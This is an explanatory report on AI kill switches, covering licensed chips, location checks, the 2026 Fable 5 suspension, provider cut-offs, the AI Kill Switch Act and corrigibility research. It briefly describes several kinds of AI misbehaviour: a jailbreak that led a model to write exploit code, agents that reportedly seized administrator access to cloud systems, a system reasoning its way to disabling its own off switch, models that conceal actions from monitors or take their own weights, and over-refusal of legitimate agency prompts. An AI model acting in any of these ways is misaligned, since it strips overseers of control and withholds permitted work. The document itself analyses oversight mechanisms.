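A licence check is only useful if the owner can't remove it. CNAS distinguishes owners who mostly comply, owners who cheat in secret and owners who openly attack the hardware. Against secret cheating, it may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find. Marks don't deter an owner who no longer lets inspectors in, so the chip itself has to withstand the attack. In 2024 CNAS judged that commercial security features were generally not built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to do better.

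Petrie's firmware version was meant to be ready sooner, within about a year. It relies on secure boot, in which a chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and on rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version without the licence check. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appeared from public documents to have both. But one faulty release can undo the scheme, because if a signed version has a flaw that lets owners skip the check, they can keep skipping it for as long as they don't update.

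Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Every block has its own counter and performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as directing data left or right. If a block has no licence, it stops doing its task and the chip's results become useless. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers usually need only one success. Each block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as the H100.

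Petrie aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who can spend months on a single chip might well unlock it, but one chip can't train or serve a large model.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case someone breaks the cryptography in one of them. The simplest kind uses no cryptography. The block and the regulator share a list of 10,000 secret random bits. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions on the list, and the regulator has to reply with the right 50 bits. Five years of monthly renewals would use 60 licences. Even after 100, an owner who has recorded every reply knows at most half of the list and would have to guess about 25 of the bits in the next reply. That takes around 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year if the block accepts one attempt a second. Daily licences would reveal nearly the whole list well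 before five years had passed. This kind of block therefore needs monthly licences, so revocation can take up to about a month to take effect.

None of this would affect chips already in use. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace existing hardware.

### The dispute over kill switches in chips

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sold there. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia replied about a week later, in English and Chinese, in a post that also opposed American proposals for tracking or disabling chips.

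In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips contain any of these features. It argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found a way to operate it could disable systems such as hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia does not object to software that tracks or erases a device if the owner chooses to install it.

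Unlike the Clipper chip, which was designed to let the government read private messages, the proposed offline licences for chips give the regulator no access to the owner's data. They also involve no shutdown signal for a hacker to imitate. CNAS had already argued in 2024 that controls on chips needed neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and it proposed putting the controls mainly on data-centre chips under export control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. This focus would exclude most of Nvidia's examples, such as game consoles and cars, but not a hospital that relies on software running in a data centre.

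The comparison with the parking brake is harder to answer. A licensed chip is like a car that the owner has paid for in full but that stops every month unless the dealer agrees to another month. Supporters can reply that much commercial software works the same way, but a data centre full of chips costs far more to replace.

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is also partly valid, even for a chip with thousands of security blocks. The blocks make it hard to run the chip without permission, but they all depend on the same regulator, so they don't help an honest owner whose permission fails to arrive. Petrie also concedes that a design flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

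An attacker who stole a copy of the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences and make the control worthless, but couldn't turn off anybody's chips, because a licence can only add to a counter. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, each chip would stop when its counter reached zero. With 30-day licences, the first chips would stop almost immediately and the last within a month. An attacker who took over the regulator's systems could choose which owners to refuse licences.

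Theft of the key would be especially hard to repair. In the 2025 design the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace it after manufacture, and the regulator would have no way to cancel the stolen key on those chips. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage. The regulator could also keep backups and split the signing power among several organisations. If any two of three must sign, no single organisation can issue or block a licence. If all three must sign, stealing the power is harder still, but any one of them can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

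A foreign government that legally controls the regulator can block licences without stealing anything. A buyer in India or Brazil could reasonably worry that Washington might do this during a trade dispute, and the Chinese accusation shows how much even the suspicion of an off switch can harm sales. Buyers already depend on Nvidia to some extent, since it signs the firmware for its chips and could presumably write an update that disabled them. But an owner can decline an update and keep using the chip, whereas a licensed chip needs its next licence to keep working.

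*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader design in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design would add a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, which would let an owner prove things about what the chip has done and will do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers a secure enclosure around the processor and compares building changes into new chips with retrofitting old ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the processor's most distinctive advantages in international agreements. Two rival countries might more readily accept a rule that binds both countries' chips than a licence that one of them could withhold. They would still have to trust whoever made the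 hardware, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by states among the problems that need more research.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American legislators have so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. A server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be further away than:

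greatest distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Relaying the message through a machine in Singapore wouldn't shorten this time, because only the chip can sign the answer. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, since ordinary network delays can cause one. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that advanced chips already have the features needed for such checks, while other mechanisms may take years of research.

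A location check detects a problem but doesn't stop the chip. A smuggler can also leave the chip offline, and then the only evidence is that it has stopped responding. To use location checks to revoke permission, a regulator would have to make a recent check a condition of the next licence.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, doesn't go that far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a statement from the House committee on China that the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it doesn't force companies to build location tracking or remote shutdown into their chips. These reports differ because the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With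 the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion, but would count periodic visits by auditors as one. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be surprise visits, so an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move equipment beforehand. The objection seems sound, and a signal from the chip would be harder to fake. The Commerce Department would decide whether to require signals.

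The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm the account. Even if Foster's memory is exact, they were discussing tracking, so his account doesn't show that Nvidia could build a licence check that resists tampering by the chip's owner.

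On December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence act, along with two other measures on chip exports, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law. When Eastland reported this, the final text wasn't public and neither chamber had voted on it.

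### Five forms of permission compared

The table compares a licensed chip and enclave-bound weights with the credentials and plain files described in earlier sections. Its entries are for the case where the chip's owner has saved no licences and nobody has broken the hardware.

| Form of permission | Can the holder copy it? | Who or what checks it | Longest revocation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Yes, and every copy works | The provider's servers, on each request | Until every server has the cancellation; nearly 23 minutes in tests of Google's older keys |
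| Self-contained token | Yes, and every copy works | The service that receives it, without asking the issuer | The token's full life, such as one hour |
| Plain weights | Yes, and every copy works | Nothing | No limit |
| Enclave-bound weights | The encrypted file, but not the key | The key server, at each start | Until the next restart, or one hour if the software has to renew hourly |
| Licensed chip | No; each licence also fits only one chip | The chip itself, with the regulator deciding on each renewal | The licence's full length, such as 30 days of running time |

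## Cutting access as a way of shutting a model down

Licensed chips remain a proposal, but Anthropic has already shut down two of its most capable models by refusing requests at the servers that run them. It released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, and both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

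### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

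Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, according to a notice from Claude's official account that 9to5Mac reproduced. New sessions started on the user's chosen default model or on the older Claude Opus 4.8, and API requests for Fable 5 returned an error.

Willison (2026), a programmer, timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The error was a 404, the same as for a retired model, with a message recommending Opus 4.8. Customers' keys still worked for every other Claude model.

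Anthropic probably spent most of those four and a half hours reading the order and deciding how to comply. Willison's log covers one account and ends at the first refusal, so it can't show how quickly the change reached Anthropic's other servers.

The directive would have let American citizens keep using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

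Checking each account holder's passport might not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig warns that the restriction could extend to foreign employees who reach the model indirectly, through a company's internal tools and automated agents. Suppose the publisher's American administrator and one of its Canadian editors use the same manuscript tool. The gateway receives the same key for both, and only the publisher knows which of them is using the tool. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to check their own staff.

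Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovCon Wire. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, 19 days after the suspension began. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

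### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government published little about its reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't explain what the danger had been.

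Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little they couldn't get elsewhere.

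Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling every model with a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a fair, transparent process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

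Anthropic's tests deserve some caution, because the company ran them itself and wanted access restored. They also cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. On June 12, officials may not have known whether the same technique would work on much more harmful tasks. A short suspension while someone checked could have been reasonable, but that argument weakened with each day that the suspension continued, and it lasted 19 days.

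The eventual fix was much narrower than the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did say this about the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government had to stop the whole model.

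### Cut-offs that providers chose

Providers also cut customers off without being ordered to. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. The figure is Anthropic's own, given while it was defending its record to the US defence department. Even so, a provider that loses revenue whenever it cuts off a customer has a reason to delay doing so.

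In the summer of 2026, OpenAI planned a much larger cut-off. Cursor is a popular tool for writing code with AI, and OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the contract, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date.

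OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and withheld future models from Cursor in the meantime.

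OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On November 12 it extended access without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and to add its newest ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether those protections resolve OpenAI's original complaint.

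OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor wouldn't have kept its models from Cursor's users. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could have put their own OpenAI keys into the tool and paid standard prices. OpenAI was threatening to withdraw a business arrangement, and it seems to have got better terms by doing so. A cut-off meant to stop something dangerous would have had to cover the individual keys as well.

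### Claude in government systems

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because every request to the model went through servers where Anthropic's decision would take effect. This wasn't true of the models in its dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions in February 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

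In a March filing quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during wartime operations. In April Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington, D.C., that it could not do this. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company's position is that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, has no technical means of controlling it and has no kill switch.

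A federal judge accepted this on August 27, writing in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The judge also noted that the government had backed away from its earlier claim. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

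By contrast, the same order describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic and its partners then had to adjust the service to suit the agency's work.

In September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government, under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority applied the word to restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's intentions but held that its motives didn't matter under this statute. The California case depended on a narrower law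 that requires an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion.

The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Anthropic can't access a model after delivery, but before delivery it decides what to train the model to refuse, and those refusals work even on a computer with no network connection. But Anthropic can't use that training to enforce a decision it makes later. If Anthropic had concluded in June that Claude Gov was dangerous, it could have warned the department and declined to supply the next version, but only the department or the company running the machines could have turned the model off.

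Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had a kill switch, since the government was citing one as grounds for excluding it. But the government, which had a strong interest in proving that the switch existed, eventually conceded that it didn't. Other customers with critical work may share the department's fear of a supplier that can stop their systems. If so, they will ask for deployments that the provider can't reach, and providers will have no kill switch for some of the most consequential uses of AI.

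### Five cases

The claim that cutting access stops the danger depends on three premises:

1. The harm can't continue without more output from the model.
2. Whoever cuts access controls every route to that model.
3. Nobody involved can get comparable output from another source.

If all three are true, the harm ends when the cut takes effect. The table applies them to five situations.

| Situation | The harm needs more output | The cut covers every route | No substitute is available |
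|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the model | Usually holds | Fails if the customer can open another account | Often fails |
| A thief uses a stolen key | Holds for new charges, fails for files already taken | Holds for every copy of that key | Fails if the thief has other keys |
| A hosted agent acts against instructions | Holds for each new decision | Holds unless the agent has gained control of the machines | Holds unless the agent can reach another model |
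| Someone else has a copy of the weights | Usually holds | Fails | Fails, since the copy is enough |
| The harm is already in motion | Fails | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

How much a ban achieves against a misusing customer depends on how long that person takes to return. If the provider bans each new account as soon as it detects the misuse, and the customer always comes back:

share of time blocked = time to return / (time to detect + time to return)

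If detection takes two days and the customer can open a new account in an hour, bans keep the customer out for only 2 per cent of the time. If identity checks raise that delay to 30 days, the figure rises to 94 per cent. The customer may also move to a competitor. Anthropic's own tests imply that somebody using Fable 5 for the tasks in Amazon's report would have lost nothing by switching to another model. A ban is most effective when the model can do something that no other available model can.

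Cancelling a stolen key protects its owner from further charges, but it does little for the people the thief is attacking with the model's help, because the thief can continue with another stolen key. GitGuardian counted more than a million leaked AI credentials in 2025, so replacements probably aren't scarce.

Cutting access works best when the provider hosts the agent's model. The agent can't choose its next action unless the model runs again, and the provider can refuse to run it whether or not the agent cooperates. This works only while the agent has no access to the provider's controls, and OpenAI's agents had obtained administrator-level access to part of its cloud before the company contained them in July 2026.

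The cut also has to come quickly. An agent that takes one action a second would have taken about 16,700 actions between the Fable 5 directive arriving and Willison losing access. A provider with a prepared procedure and no legal letter to interpret should be much faster, but it may not know which of its millions of sessions belongs to the faulty agent. The customer running the agent does know, and could stop only that agent. Many customers seem unprepared to do so. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The software company Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells products for controlling data, so the figure may be too high.

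Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. Suppose the publisher's agent is moving 1,000 manuscripts to a new archive, deleting each original as it goes, and will update the catalogue at the end. If the provider stops it after 600, the catalogue points to 600 files that are no longer there. The manuscripts are safe, but somebody needs a log of the agent's actions to find them.

Cutting access doesn't shut a model down for someone who has a copy of the weights and can run it without the developer. Claude Gov is a lawful example, since the customer and Anthropic's partners could keep running it after Anthropic had closed all its own services.

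Even complete control of a model can't stop harm that is already under way. Anyone who had the exploit code in Amazon's report could still run it after Anthropic disabled Fable 5. Nor does a shutdown remove malicious software that an agent has installed or reverse a fraudulent payment that a bank has processed. It can even slow the response, because defenders lose the model too. That may be why the government let critical-infrastructure organisations regain access to Mythos 5 first, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

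### Systems that accept being switched off

Refusing to run a model cuts it off from the outside, and this works the same way whatever the model would prefer. Researchers also study how to design a system that would not resist being cut off even if it could. Such a design matters most for an agent that might gain access to its own controls.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "corrigible" in *Corrigibility* (2015) for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They ask that it tolerate shutdown and not deceive or manipulate its operators. It should also keep safety measures working, or at least report that they have broken, and preserve the operators' control over any new systems it builds.

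An ordinary goal-directed system has a reason to prevent its operator from switching it off. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and none if an operator presses the off button first. The chance of that is 20 per cent. The system can expect 8 points if it leaves the button alone, but gets 10 if it disables the button. Awarding 12 points for being switched off doesn't help, because the system then does best by alarming the operator into pressing the button.

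Soares and colleagues examine a compromise called utility indifference. When the operator presses the shutdown button, the system receives the score it would otherwise have expected, here 10 points. It therefore gains nothing by preventing or provoking the press, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into a sub-agent. None of the paper's proposals met all of its requirements, and they left the problem open.

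*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, takes a different approach. Instead of adjusting the reward for shutdown, it makes the system uncertain about its goal. A robot wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action with an unknown value U to the human, and it has three options:

value of acting at once = E[U]

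value of switching itself off = 0

value of waiting for the human's decision = E[max(U, 0)]

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The last line assumes that the human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The paper's central result is that, under this assumption, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

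Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 120. Acting at once is worth 12 on average (60 minus 48). Waiting is worth 60, because the human prevents the loss. The robot therefore has its own reason to leave the switch alone, since a press means the action would have been a mistake.

The result depends mainly on the human being rational, which here means knowing the action's value and choosing accordingly. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 60 − 108e in the example, and it remains the best option as long as e is below about 44 per cent. A more confident robot should tolerate much less error. If it is 99 per cent sure the action is good, it should ignore a human who is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

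That would be the right decision if the robot's confidence were justified. A robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it would disregard the switch in exactly the cases where people need it. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that programming errors in what such a system believes about human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems that would obey the command under much weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly. The game also leaves out any loss from waiting, which would be considerable for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

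Corrigible design and cutting access from outside protect against different failures. Cutting access can stop a badly designed system, provided that the system can't interfere with the controls. A corrigible system wouldn't interfere even if it could. But if a corrigible model is stolen, it would accept shutdown only from whoever is operating it, and the thief has no wish to shut it down. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, which may remove its corrigibility.

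### The cost to people who depend on the model

Shutting down a model cuts off the people who rely on it along with those who misuse it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A writer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, lost a software project that had been going well with Fable 5 and found the older Claude models much less accurate at it. Other shutdowns could probably do more harm, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies could have built anything important on it by then.

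Removing an established model takes much longer. After designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the defence department gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems. Smaller organisations may find it harder to cope with a sudden loss of access. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller organisations are more likely to depend on a single model, while large companies can afford to invest in several.

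A fallback model keeps the work going but may do it less well. If the publisher's script gets 2 per cent of summaries wrong with Fable 5 and 6 per cent with its replacement, 1,000 manuscripts a week would produce 60 bad summaries instead of 20. An editor who had stopped checking the summaries would need to start checking again. In June, Anthropic moved new chat sessions to another model automatically but returned an error to programs. The error is less convenient, but the owner can see from it that something has changed. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers, their data rules and their testing requirements before they send work to another model.

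Which fallback will work depends on what somebody has cut off.

| Fallback | One model suspended everywhere | The customer's account closed | All hosted frontier models suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | Works | Fails | Fails, unless the order spares older models |
| The same model through a cloud company | Fails | May work, if the cloud company manages access itself | Fails |
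| A model from another provider | Works | Works | Fails, unless the order spares older models |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Works | Works | Works |

Only the open-weight model works in all three cases, so a customer that wants protection from every kind of shutdown needs at least one open-weight model. Laws such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act could push more companies to use them.

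Automatic fallbacks can also undermine a shutdown. A company may have set its software to try a second platform whenever the first returns an error. If the second platform is slow to disable the same model, the software will keep using the model even though no one decided to break the rule. Greenberg Traurig tells companies to look for these fallbacks and to record when they suspended access and what they used instead.

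Notice gives customers time to choose and test a replacement. Cursor's users had 76 days, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but Fable 5's users had a few hours at most. Notice suits a cut-off that results from a business decision or a contract dispute. When the model is an immediate danger, notice defeats the purpose of the cut-off, because anyone misusing the model can continue until the notice period ends.

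As a compromise, OpenAI kept supplying Cursor with the models developers already relied on during the notice period but withheld new ones. This kept the more powerful Astra model from a customer OpenAI distrusted. The law offers little protection to customers who get no notice. Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those the provider cuts off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

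Notice of a cut-off creates work for developers even when the cut-off never happens. A developer who moved a project off OpenAI's models in October to meet the November deadline learned in December that the work had been unnecessary.

Restricting a model before its general release avoids most of these problems, because nobody depends on it yet. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Everyone else had to wait for the model, but the restriction didn't interrupt any work they were already doing with it.

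## Kill-switch laws and bills

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had no statute written for shutting down an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) covers the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the suspension shows the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it.

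Six weeks later, on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both the June suspension and the Hugging Face incident, though the bill as written might not have applied to either.

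### What companies would have to be able to do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring four abilities. The table lists the mechanisms that a provider of hosted models could use for each one.

| Required ability | How a provider could do it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Refuse new requests at the gateway and halt work on the model servers | Queued batches and replies already under way |
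| End user access | Refuse users' keys and tokens and close their sessions | Customers of cloud companies that check credentials themselves |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Mark the account inactive, or screen requests with a classifier | New accounts, and requests worded to get past the classifier |
| Shut the model down | Unload the weights from every server, or cut the power | Copies on machines that the provider doesn't control |

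The bill doesn't explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping inference. One sensible distinction is how easily the model can be restarted. A provider that only stops inference can leave the weights loaded and resume service within seconds, but if it unloads them everywhere, somebody has to restart the model deliberately. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that large data centres have backup systems to save work during an outage. If a provider cuts the power at one site, the model may therefore keep running at another unless the provider also turns off the automatic transfer of work between them.

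Suspending a pattern of use is probably the hardest of the four to do well, because the provider has to recognise the pattern from the content of requests, as Anthropic's classifier for the Fable 5 jailbreak does.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the model's output, limit users' access, reduce the model's computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Slowing an agent from one action a second to one a minute, for example, would give its operator more time to examine each action. The sponsors announced that the bill would establish this graduated framework, but its text would only require the Secretary to consider it. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

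Some companies already sell similar controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only if the product tracks every credential the agent has.

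### Emergency orders

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events counts:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
2. Conduct by the model that its developer or operator didn't intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
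3. Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the event involving deaths or economic damage requires actual harm. The bill gives examples of lost control, such as a model that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the definition isn't limited to them. Read literally, it would include a publisher's agent that is told to sort a folder and starts rewriting the files instead. The main safeguard against a full shutdown over such a mishap is the requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident.

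Supporters sometimes describe the power as broader than it is. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, describes an authority to require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks", but under the Act's text the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred.

A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its logs and measurements), notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The duty to preserve prevents the company from destroying evidence and makes a mistaken shutdown reversible, but it also leaves weights that someone could steal. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report the incident to Congress.

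The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The Secretary has five days to reply, and failure to reply counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a model could stay offline until the Secretary lifts the order or the court intervenes.

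Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from a model, but a company that earns $36.5 billion a year could pay it and keep four fifths of its revenue. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would probably worry the larger company more than the fine.

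A company can avoid a penalty for a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found during a routine check, but the exemption also seems to cover a switch that fails in an emergency because of a bug, provided the company fixes the bug within 30 days.

### Which models and incidents count

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an API, hosted service or similar means, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

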